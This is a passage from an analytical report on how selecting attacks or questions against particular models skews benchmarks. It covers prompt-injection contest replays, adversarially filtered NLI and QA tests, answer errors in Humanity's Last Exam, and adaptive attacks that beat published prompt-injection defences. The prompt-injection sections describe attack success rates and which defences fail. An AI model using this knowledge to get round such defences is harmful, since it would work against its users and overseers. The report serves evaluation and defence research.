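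The agent is a more likely cause. Participants wrote their attacks for an assistant with a single tool and had time to learn what worked on it. OpenClaw gives the model different instructions and tools, so an attack that imitates the old assistant's messages may no longer make sense. If this is right, the 2.83% figure is weak evidence of how safe an OpenClaw user is, because a real attacker would rewrite the email to suit OpenClaw. For the same reason, 47% is a poor estimate for any agent that differs much from the one in the contest. Cheng and Tsao's figures need some caution, because they do not define a first-phase success precisely and they credit the contest to the wrong researchers. But an error in the definition would have to be very large to account for a 17-fold gap.

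The results also differ by scenario. Attacks from the first scenario that used a search system worked 7.13% of the time, compared with 1.46% for those from the two-email scenario. Participants who reached the search scenario may have been more skilled, and their emails had passed an extra step. As in the Arena, though, the difference may come from the scenarios rather than the attacks.

### A baseline of 100%

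Cheng and Tsao then selected a second time, testing two defences on the 649 attacks that had beaten their undefended agent. One defence makes the agent turn each email into a structured summary before acting on it. The other splits the work between two agents, one that reads emails but cannot send them, and one that can send emails but sees only the first agent's summary. The summary alone reduced the successful attacks to 92, splitting the agent reduced them to two, and using both defences reduced them to zero.

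The paper reports these results against a baseline of 100%, which is that high only because the researchers had discarded every attack that failed. Against that baseline, the summary appears to cut successful attacks by a factor of seven. The paper does not report a rerun of the 649 attacks on the undefended agent. If 48% had succeeded again, the average in ART, that would be about 312 attacks, and the summary would have cut successes by a factor of a little more than three. In the extreme case, where all 22,899 attacks were equally good and the 649 succeeded by luck, only about 18 would have succeeded again. The 92 successes against the summary would then suggest that it made attacks more likely to succeed.

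The result for the split agent holds even in that extreme case, because two successes are well below 18. It is also to be expected, since the agent that reads the attack cannot send email. The same selection affects the scaled-up figures. Cheng and Tsao estimate that the summary would reduce the ASR over all 22,899 attacks to 0.40%, but this assumes that none of the 22,250 attacks that failed once would succeed on another try. Running the undefended agent again on the same 649 attacks would have taken little extra work and would have shown how much each defence contributed.

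### Still useful, or selected for strength?

The organisers' replay supports, in a limited sense, the view that attacks written by people against known defences stay useful for years, though the result could also come from choosing strong attacks. Hundreds of old emails still work on GPT-5 mini, even in an unfamiliar agent, and the Tensor Trust attacks, whose selection rule is public, succeed against the model up to a quarter of the time. A developer whose agent falls for one of these attacks has learned something important with almost no effort.

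Without the list of replayed attacks, the 22% for GPT-5 cannot be compared with the 0.2% on AgentDojo, so the gap does not show that contest attacks are a hundred times stronger. The ranking in the replay is more believable than the rates, because all four models presumably faced the same attacks, and the three models also tested on AgentDojo rank in the same order there.

Because the pool is public, anyone could settle most of this by drawing 1,000 attacks at random from all the attempts and 1,000 from the full successes, then running both sets in the contest's assistant and in one other agent. This would take 4,000 runs per model, a tenth of the number Dziemian and colleagues used to measure transfer, and would separate the effect of selection from the effect of the agent.

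The replays also stop at models from 2025. *LLMail-Inject* reports results for two newer models, 18% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2% for GPT-5.2, but it used new prompts, so these results don't measure how well the contest's own attacks still work. The smaller model again did much worse than the larger one, even though it is more recent.

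## Reading and inference tests built against one language model

It is unclear how much selection affected the results of the LLMail-Inject replays. Older experiments on language understanding, mostly from 2019 to 2021, isolate the effect of selection much better. Researchers built several versions of a test, each selected against a different model, and compared how that model and others scored. The models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are tiny by current standards and obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the selection rules closely resemble those behind the security benchmarks.

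For some of these tests, people wrote questions until a given model got one wrong. For others, a program took an existing set of questions and removed those that were easy for a given model.

### Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage and a sentence called the hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. Guessing gives a score of about 33%.

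For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify. Each worker received a passage and a target answer, saw the model's answer after every attempt, and kept trying until the model was wrong or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten in later ones). Two other people checked each success, and a third decided if those two disagreed. The test sets contain only confirmed errors of the attacked model, and make up 3,200 of the roughly 169,000 examples in the whole dataset.

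In round 1 the workers attacked BERT. In round 2 they attacked RoBERTa, a stronger model whose training data included the data from round 1, and in round 3 they attacked a RoBERTa whose training data also included round 2. For the last two rounds, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

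| Model and training data | Ordinary test | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 86.7 | 0.0 (attacked) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, with round 1 | 86.3 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa, with round 1 | 90.9 | 68.7 | 19.3 (attacked) | 22.0 |
| BERT, with rounds 1 and 2 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
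| RoBERTa, with rounds 1 and 2 | 91.0 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (attacked) |

With the same training data, RoBERTa leads BERT by four points on the ordinary test and by 48 on the examples written against BERT. BERT scores zero on those examples because each was chosen for having fooled it, and a classifier like BERT gives the same answer every time. On the examples written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa trails a similarly trained BERT by 13 points in both rounds, even though it was also trained on a fact-checking dataset.

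The second row is the most relevant to security benchmarks. Nobody attacked that version of RoBERTa, which was trained only on ordinary data, but it still scored lower than the equivalent BERT in rounds 2 and 3. The penalty therefore extends to close relatives of the attacked model, which supports the concern that a benchmark collected partly on Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be harder for Sonnet 5 than for an unrelated model.

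The choice of model also affected which weaknesses the test contains. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 examples from each round by hand and found that 38% of those in round 1 involved numbers or dates. The share in round 3 was less than half that, but the passages had also changed, from Wikipedia alone to a mix that included news and fiction. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled all three development sets so that researchers could compare models on each kind of inference.

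### The same task with three different targets

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the procedure the same and changed only the model, which makes it a cleaner comparison than Adversarial NLI, where the passages and training data also changed between rounds. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and marked the words in the passage that answered it. If the model's answer overlapped too much with theirs, they had to try again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions each against BiDAF (a model from 2017), BERT and RoBERTa.

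They then trained ten new copies of each model on SQuAD, an ordinary set of questions of the same kind. The table shows how often the copies gave exactly the right answer.

| Model | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.7% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT | 74.8% | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.2% | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |

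RoBERTa beat BERT by seven points on the questions written against BERT but lost by one point on those written against RoBERTa. The choice of target therefore shifted the comparison by eight points, several times the difference between the two models on SQuAD. Even when both models also trained on all the adversarial questions, the model each set was written against still did slightly worse on it than the other model.

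The copies that workers had attacked scored zero on the sets built against them. New copies, which differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training examples, got 12% to 24% right. (BERT's figure was 19% in another set of runs.) Some of the errors the workers found were therefore specific to one training run. This is similar to regression to the mean when attacks are rerun, except that the chance variation comes from the model's training rather than its choice of words. A developer who retrained an attacked model without improving it would see its score rise.

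BiDAF scored lowest of the three models on every question set, and it scored lower on questions written against the other two models than on those written against itself. A weak model gains little from not being the target, because questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for all models. Similarly, the attacks that succeeded against the most robust models in ART and the Arena transferred best to other models.

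### Writing to fool a model

A question can end up in such a test because the writer was aiming at the model's weaknesses or because the filter kept it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated these two causes with an experiment. They randomly assigned workers to write questions to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or with no model to fool. All workers saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

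BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". In an equally large random sample of questions from workers trying to fool BERT, 103 began with "when", and among the questions that succeeded, only 50 did. A little under half of the decline therefore came from what people chose to write, and the rest came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Similarly, publishing every attack submitted to a security contest would remove only the bias caused by filtering.

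The experiment mainly tested whether such questions make good training data. RoBERTa answered 6 to 10 percentage points more questions correctly on the three sets from Bartolo and colleagues when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary ones. But on most of the 12 other datasets, the models did better after training on ordinary questions, and for BERT this advantage was significant on nine. Adding the adversarial questions to the original training data, instead of using them alone, reduced the harm. Questions that had fooled the model were also generally worse training material than a random sample of the questions people wrote to try to fool it.

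Attacks differ from reading questions, so the result may not carry over directly. But it gives reason to doubt that a developer who trains on contest data, as the sponsors of ART and the Arena could, will gain as much against other attacks as on the benchmark. Adversarial NLI tests this more directly, because Nie and colleagues used some workers' examples only in the test set. Models trained on all three rounds scored three to five points lower on these workers' examples than on the whole test set, while models trained only on ordinary data scored about the same on both. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but the pattern suggests that the models trained on all three rounds had partly learned the habits of particular writers. The organisers of a security contest could run the same check by leaving some participants' attacks out of the data they share.

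### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose model A gets a share a of a pool of questions wrong, model B gets a share b wrong, and the organisers keep only the questions that A gets wrong. A's error rate on the kept questions is then 100%. If r is the correlation between the two models' errors, B's error rate is

b + r √( b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a ).

This is the covariance identity from the start of the report, applied to the rule "keep the question if A fails". If the two models' errors are independent, r is zero and B's error rate stays at b. For example, if both models get 90% of 1,000 questions right, the organisers keep the 100 that A got wrong, and B still gets 90 of those right. The filtered test is then a list of A's mistakes and is no harder for B than the original. If r is 0.5, B gets 45 right. If the two models make exactly the same mistakes, both score zero and the filter favours neither.

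The more B's errors overlap with A's, the harder the test is for B and the smaller A's disadvantage. A third model is also penalised according to how much its errors overlap with A's, so a close relative of A loses more than an unrelated model of the same quality. The check in b³ does not remove this penalty, because it excludes only a model's own attacks.

Round 1 of Adversarial NLI gives a rough estimate of r. BERT made confirmed errors on about 18% of the examples collected, and RoBERTa got 52% of the resulting test set wrong. If RoBERTa had also failed on 18% of all the examples, r would be about 0.4. RoBERTa is the stronger model, so it probably failed on fewer, which would make r higher. If the two models' errors had been independent, RoBERTa would have gotten 18% or less of the test set wrong. The models therefore clearly shared many weaknesses, but not enough to make the test fair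 to BERT.

### Filtering by program

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), a program meant to remove questions that a model can answer from superficial clues, such as a word that happens to occur mostly with one answer. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI, a standard inference dataset, with three different filter models, which decide which questions are easy. The table shows the scores after filtering.

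| Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points | 88.1% |
| ESIM, an older model | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT is largest when BERT is the filter, as one would expect if filtering with a model lowers that model's score more than others'. But RoBERTa also leads on the set it filtered itself, and BERT scores lower there than on its own set. The stronger filter evidently made the test so much harder for all models that this outweighed the disadvantage of being the filter. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data, which differed in size between the versions, so some of the differences in score may come from training.

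Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, modified AFLite to filter only the evaluation questions.

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data (10% for the inference datasets).
2. Run the remaining training questions and all the evaluation questions through it, and save the model's internal representation of each one as a list of numbers.
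3. Split the training questions at random 64 times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part, using only the saved numbers, and have it answer the other part and all the evaluation questions.
4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these classifiers that answered it correctly.
5. Remove every evaluation question with a score of at least 0.75, along with a limited number of the most predictable training questions.
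6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with what is left, until too few training questions qualify for removal. The remaining evaluation questions are the filtered test.

The classifiers never train on the evaluation questions, and the models under test are separate copies trained on the full training data. A model's poor score on its own filtered set therefore reflects weaknesses that persist across training runs. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, BERT's score of zero was automatic.

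### Eighteen models as filter and as subject

Phang and colleagues used 18 pretrained models both to filter the questions and as the models being tested. They used two inference datasets (SNLI and the similar MNLI) and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. In most cases, the first filtering pass removed more than half of the questions.

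Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered every model's score. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The filtering therefore made the test harder for models that were not used as filters, as intended.

Filtering also changed the order of the models, and the new order depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the set it had filtered itself than on the full set. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. On the multiple-choice questions, the better models still tended to rank higher, but on the inference datasets strong filters scrambled the ranking.

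Changes in rank exaggerate the size of this penalty. With the strongest filter, scores on the inference datasets fell within a range of about ten points, or 0.6 points per model on average, so losing two points could drop a model three places. Phang and colleagues note that as more of the easy questions are removed, models guess more and their order becomes more random. This can explain the unstable rankings, but random movement would also have moved some models up on the sets built against them, and none moved up.

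They also tested their models on the human-written questions from Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*, after ordinary training only. These questions were harder for all the models, especially when the writers had attacked a stronger one. RoBERTa scored well below chance in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, while most other models were near chance. Their 18 models included only two of the attacked ones, so they describe this as a sign of unfairness, not firm evidence. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it.

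By that standard, BERT's 0% in round 1 doesn't measure how hard the questions are, and RoBERTa's 47.6% is the informative figure. The 100% baseline in the OpenClaw experiment has the same problem.

### Questions on which people disagree

Five people labelled each evaluation question in the two inference datasets, and the official answer was the one that at least three of them chose. In MNLI, an average of 88.5% of the labels agreed with the official answer. Agreement was 73.2% for questions that remained after the strongest filter and about 91% for those it removed in its first pass. SNLI showed nearly the same pattern, and on both datasets agreement tended to fall as the filter model got stronger.

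This happens because the filter removes the questions that models get right. A strong model answers most clear questions correctly, so a high proportion of the remaining questions are difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Phang and colleagues could not tell these three kinds apart. The human scores in the table above also fall from 88.1% to 77.8% as the filter gets stronger. Bartolo and colleagues found that other people could answer 88% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. They discarded the questions that people could not answer from the test sets.

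Filtering with several models might spread the penalty more evenly, but Phang and colleagues note that it would not solve this problem, because every filter they tried selected disputed questions. When people split three to two on a question, a model that gives the minority answer has not clearly made a mistake. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these questions and scoring models on how well they predict the whole range of human answers.

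### A model left out of the filter

In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) kept one model out of the filter to see whether the selected questions would be hard for it too. Their dataset, BBNLI-next, tests inference models for social bias. The premises are real statements about social groups, and the hypotheses are generalisations that do not follow from them, such as that women are less suited to programming. The correct answer is always "neither".

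The existing version of the test was too easy. The researchers used BERT to generate new words for the hypotheses and kept an example if ELECTRA, RoBERTa or BART got it wrong. They left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of this selection. They then removed unsuitable sentences by hand and added a counterpart to each example with the social groups swapped, whether or not any model got the counterpart wrong.

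| Model | Original test | BBNLI-next |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (left out of the filter) | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| RoBERTa | 97.4% | about 67% |
| BART | 96.4% | 60.2% |
| ELECTRA | 91.8% | 33.8% |

ALBERT rose from third place to first but lost 27 points, so most of the difficulty carried over to it. Some of that loss may come from the new wording rather than the filter. The paper does not give ALBERT's score on the rewritten sentences before filtering, which would separate the two, but the other three models' error rates allow an estimate. BERT's suggestions produced roughly 83,000 candidates, of which RoBERTa got about 4% wrong, BART 6% and ELECTRA 11%. If ALBERT's error rate was in that range and its errors were independent of theirs, it should have got 4% to 11% of the final set wrong. It got 31% wrong, which suggests that its errors overlapped heavily with theirs, although the manual checks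 may also have changed the mix of sentences.

The overlap is unsurprising because all four models had trained on the same four inference datasets. A model from a developer with different data might have lost much less. RoBERTa's disadvantage was small because ELECTRA made about two and a half times as many errors during filtering. More than half of the selected examples were included because of ELECTRA, so it bore most of the disadvantage. When organisers keep every example that at least one of several models gets wrong, the weakest model largely determines what the test contains.

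### What happened to the tests

Newer models soon did better on tests built against weak ones. After training on all the adversarial questions, RoBERTa gave exactly correct answers to nearly 60% of the set written against BiDAF, close to the 63% that non-expert humans managed. By 2021, the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on every round of Adversarial NLI without training on any of it.

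Adversarial NLI was also one of the four datasets used to train all the models in the bias audit. A later version of the audit paper adds results for generative models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, which gave biased answers to only 3% to 7% of the examples in BBNLI-next. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers simplified the task to a yes-or-no question for the generative models. Some individual rates were also much higher than these averages, such as 19% for Mixtral on the stereotype of women as homemakers.

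Nie and colleagues expected their test to become too easy eventually and planned to collect another round when it did. Researchers later built Dynabench, an online platform for collecting such data continuously, and Kaushik and colleagues based their collection tool on it. A new round, like the regular contests that the Arena's organisers want, makes the test difficult again, but it also penalises whichever models the participants attack in that round.

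## Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answers that survive the filter

Phang and colleagues found that strong filters leave behind questions on which people disagree, but they could not tell how many of these had a wrong official answer. Auditors have since tried to estimate how common such errors are in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. Their figures range from about 15% to 30%, depending on the subject and what counts as an error.

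### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection procedure much like an attack contest. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions with a single checkable answer, and the submission system immediately tried each question on leading models. Text-only questions went to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Questions with an image went only to the first four. If the answer was a word or number, every model had to get it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess.

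Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions (19%) that the models failed to answer correctly. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the remaining questions. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews with suggested improvements. In the second, reviewers and organisers chose the final set from the questions with good ratings. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. This was probably unavoidable with 13,000 highly specialised questions, but it meant that reviewers accepted many official answers on the contributor's word.

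The first release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers then offered rewards for reporting errors until 21 March 2025 and settled on 2,500 questions on 3 April. Both dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The organisers also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

### How 5% becomes 26%

Suppose that a share w of submissions have a wrong official answer, that the filter models fail a share u of these, and that they all fail a share q of the sound questions. Among the questions that pass the filter, the share with a wrong answer is

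wu / (wu + (1 − w)q).

Suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong official answer. A model will rarely give that answer, whether or not it knows the right one, so u, the share of these questions that pass the filter, might be 98%. If all the models fail the same 15% of the sound questions, the share of wrong answers among the questions that pass is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.1425), or about 26%, roughly five times the share among submissions.

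The table keeps w and u fixed and changes only how good the models are.

| Sound questions that all filter models fail | Submissions that pass | Wrong answers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 33% | 15% |
| 15% | 19% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 6% | 84% |

Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so the filter removes more of them, but these models are no better at matching a wrong answer. Adding more models to the filter has the same effect. The contributors are equally careful in every row, yet in the last row most of the questions that pass the filter have wrong answers.

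The third row has about the same pass rate as HLE, though its 5% and 98% are invented. If reviewers rejected sound and faulty questions equally often, 26% of the final set would still be faulty. For that share to fall to the organisers' estimate of 15.4%, faulty questions would have to pass review about half as often as sound ones.

The contributor gets no warning either, because all six models can fail because the question is very hard or because the official answer is wrong. If most of the models agree on an answer other than the official one, they may share a misconception, but the official answer may also be wrong. The organisers could have sent just these questions to a reviewer who had more than five minutes to check each one.

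### The same problem with rare attacks

In an attack contest, the judge's mistakes correspond to the exam's wrong official answers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 0.2% of failures as successes, which would be very good for an LLM judge. If 8.5% of attempts on a model really succeed, 100,000 attempts produce 7,650 genuine recorded successes and 183 false ones, so 2% of the recorded successes are wrong. If only 0.5% really succeed, the same number of attempts produces 450 genuine recorded successes and 199 false ones, so 31% are wrong.

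These are roughly the success rates the Arena recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A quota makes the problem worse because it keeps a larger share of the successes against robust models, where false successes are most common. A second judge, like the stricter one in ART, removes only the mistakes that the two judges don't share.

The Arena's attacks on Opus 4.5 were probably much better than the invented figures suggest. In most scenarios a program also had to confirm the harmful action, and the attacks held up well on reruns. Contest organisers can check an attack by rerunning it and looking at what the agent did. Rerunning the models on a question whose official answer is wrong produces the same failure, so HLE needed people to solve the questions again.

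### The chemistry and biology audit

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, made the best-known attempt to check the exam's answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its agent Crow and some independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected the questions, and that it published a smaller vetted set.

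Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had hired students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. After the first sample, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. On the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers, or about 385 questions if that rate holds for the whole test. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health, where FutureHouse had found the most problems, they estimated the rate at about 18%.

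Much of the difference between 18% and 29% comes from the counting rule. When the organisers counted a question as disputed if a single reviewer objected, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. They also make the fair point that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Finally, they argue that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. That is a reason to be cautious about FutureHouse's figure, but it is also a problem for HLE, because an answer that nobody else can check is a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

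Neither audit can show how many of the errors the filter caused, because that would require auditing the rejected questions too. If 5% of those had wrong answers, compared with 15% to 18% of the final set, selection would account for most of the errors in HLE.

### A corrected edition

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba, including on its Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. In the first stage, outside experts checked each question, several models tried it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and a final reviewer chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the question needed an unusual assumption.

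These numbers overstate HLE's flaws as a test, because many of the faults were only in the written solution, which doesn't affect the score. About half of the questions that failed the first stage still had a valid official answer. But the errors go well beyond chemistry and biology. Mathematics makes up about two fifths of HLE, and 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the first stage had an invalid answer, close to the 38% for biology and medicine.

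One of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the chip produce slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. A model that gave this answer to the original question would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter. The contributor may have been thinking of real hardware, though, so the revision is partly a choice between two readings of the question.

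Zhai and colleagues then compared scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The middle columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they revised. The last column is an estimate for the other questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions |
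|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The estimate is possible because only the revised questions changed. Gemini gained 29.9 points on those and 7.8 points overall, so they must make up about 26% of the test. The scores of the other four models in the table also give 26%. (The published scores for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, left out here, give 29% and 24%, perhaps because of small errors in the figures.) Some revisions only fixed the wording or notation, so fewer than 26% of the questions had a wrong answer. The 26% figure matches the invented example by coincidence.

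After correction, the revised questions are easier than the others for most of these models, and much easier for Grok 4.1. This would be expected if the filter let them in by mistake, since a question with a wrong reference answer could defeat all the filter models without being as hard as a sound one.

A less flattering explanation is that the revised answers may lean towards what models tend to say, because models helped find the faults and suggest the repairs. An error that models share with the official answer would also be harder to notice. The experts had the final say, but a fair test would have had them repair a sample without seeing any model's output.

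The correction changed the scores much more than the ranking. All seven models kept their order, except that the correction separated Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which the paper lists with identical original scores. GPT-5.2 came closer to Gemini 3 Pro, with the gap falling from 7.1 points to 4.9. The models were also better calibrated on the revised questions, meaning that their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, apparently because many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

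### More than the filter models' quirks

A sceptic could say that HLE measures only the blind spots of a few models from 2024. As expected, the filter models did badly on the final set. Phan and colleagues report 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. These scores are above zero partly because models sometimes guess right on a second try (regression to the mean) and partly because of the allowance for multiple-choice questions. The organisers warn that small differences near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress.

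But models outside the filter did no better at first. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. On the 3,000 questions in an early version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Grok 2 scored 3.8%, between GPT-4o at 3.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.3%. If the filter models' errors had been unique to them, DeepSeek-R1 should have scored at least as well on the final set as on the average submission. The filter rejected about 81% of attempts, each because at least one model answered correctly. With at most six models in the filter, they must have answered at least 14% of the attempts correctly on average, and probably far more, since several models will have solved the same easy questions. DeepSeek-R1's 8.5% is well below that, so its errors clearly overlapped with theirs.

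Scores have risen steadily along with the general ability of later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3% in 2025, and by August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on 2,158 text-only questions. If the benchmark were only a list of earlier models' quirks, the first good model from a new developer would have scored highly, so the sceptic's claim is hard to defend. Some of the rise may come from training on the questions, which have been public since January 2025. The organisers kept a private set to detect this.

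GPT-4o scored 2.7% largely because the organisers had removed the questions it could answer, so the rise from there to 55.5% exaggerates the progress. The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 isn't affected in this way, because neither model was used to filter the questions.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested models on 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and analysed the results of 29. A single general ability explained most of the variation in results, and subject labels added almost nothing. With so few models, they could not rule out small differences between subjects. GPT-4o, the only filter model among the 29, had an unusually low estimated ability, with a wide margin of error. They attributed this to an unstable estimate, but selection against GPT-4o would also produce a low estimate.

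All 29 models got 85 of the questions (17%) wrong. If 29 models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that all of them miss is about 0.15%, so guessing would leave perhaps one such question in the whole set. On most of the 85, the models must tend to pick the same wrong options, or the official answer must be wrong. Checking these 85 separately would be a quick way to find errors, but nobody seems to have done it.

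### Errors near the top of the scale

Wrong official answers mattered less when models failed nearly every question. Suppose that 18% of the official answers are wrong and that models never match them. Those questions would account for about a fifth of o1's failures but 40% of Claude Fable 5's. A perfect model would score 82%, and Fable 5 would already be right on about two thirds of the questions that have correct official answers.

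The best models are also hard to tell apart. Sharma and colleagues found that the multiple-choice questions measure moderate ability most precisely and are much less informative for the strongest models. The 0.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 is less than one standard error on 2,158 questions, even if every official answer is right.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Its replacement is HLE-Diamond, a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions. The questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

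Whether HLE-Diamond is more accurate depends on how its organisers chose the 1,000 questions. If they started from questions that experts had solved again, the share of wrong official answers should be much lower. If they mainly kept questions that current models still fail, they repeated the original filter with better models. If 18% of a test's official answers are wrong, keeping only the questions that a model like Claude Fable 5 fails would raise that share to about 40%.

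## Fixed attack sets compared with attackers who adapt

The contest benchmarks are fixed attack sets, meaning the attacks do not change in response to the model tested. An adaptive attacker, who may be a person or a program, sees how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt. A company that deploys an agent needs to know whether a low score on a fixed set predicts resistance to such an attacker.

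In principle it need not. If p(a,m) is again the chance that attack a works on model m, then for any one scenario

average of p over the fixed set ≤ highest p in the set ≤ highest p over all possible attacks.

The success rate of a fixed attack set is only a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attack. If the selected attacks work 20% of the time, the best attack works at least that often, but if they never work, its success rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

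### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero, typically after testing with known attacks or automated ones that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, usually a program that kept revising its attacks. They got ASRs above 90% against most of the defences.

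Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so the model can tell it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content, and RPO adds an optimised safety instruction. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model to resist attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks, and Data Sentinel and MELON run hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

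The adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. With Data Sentinel in place, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

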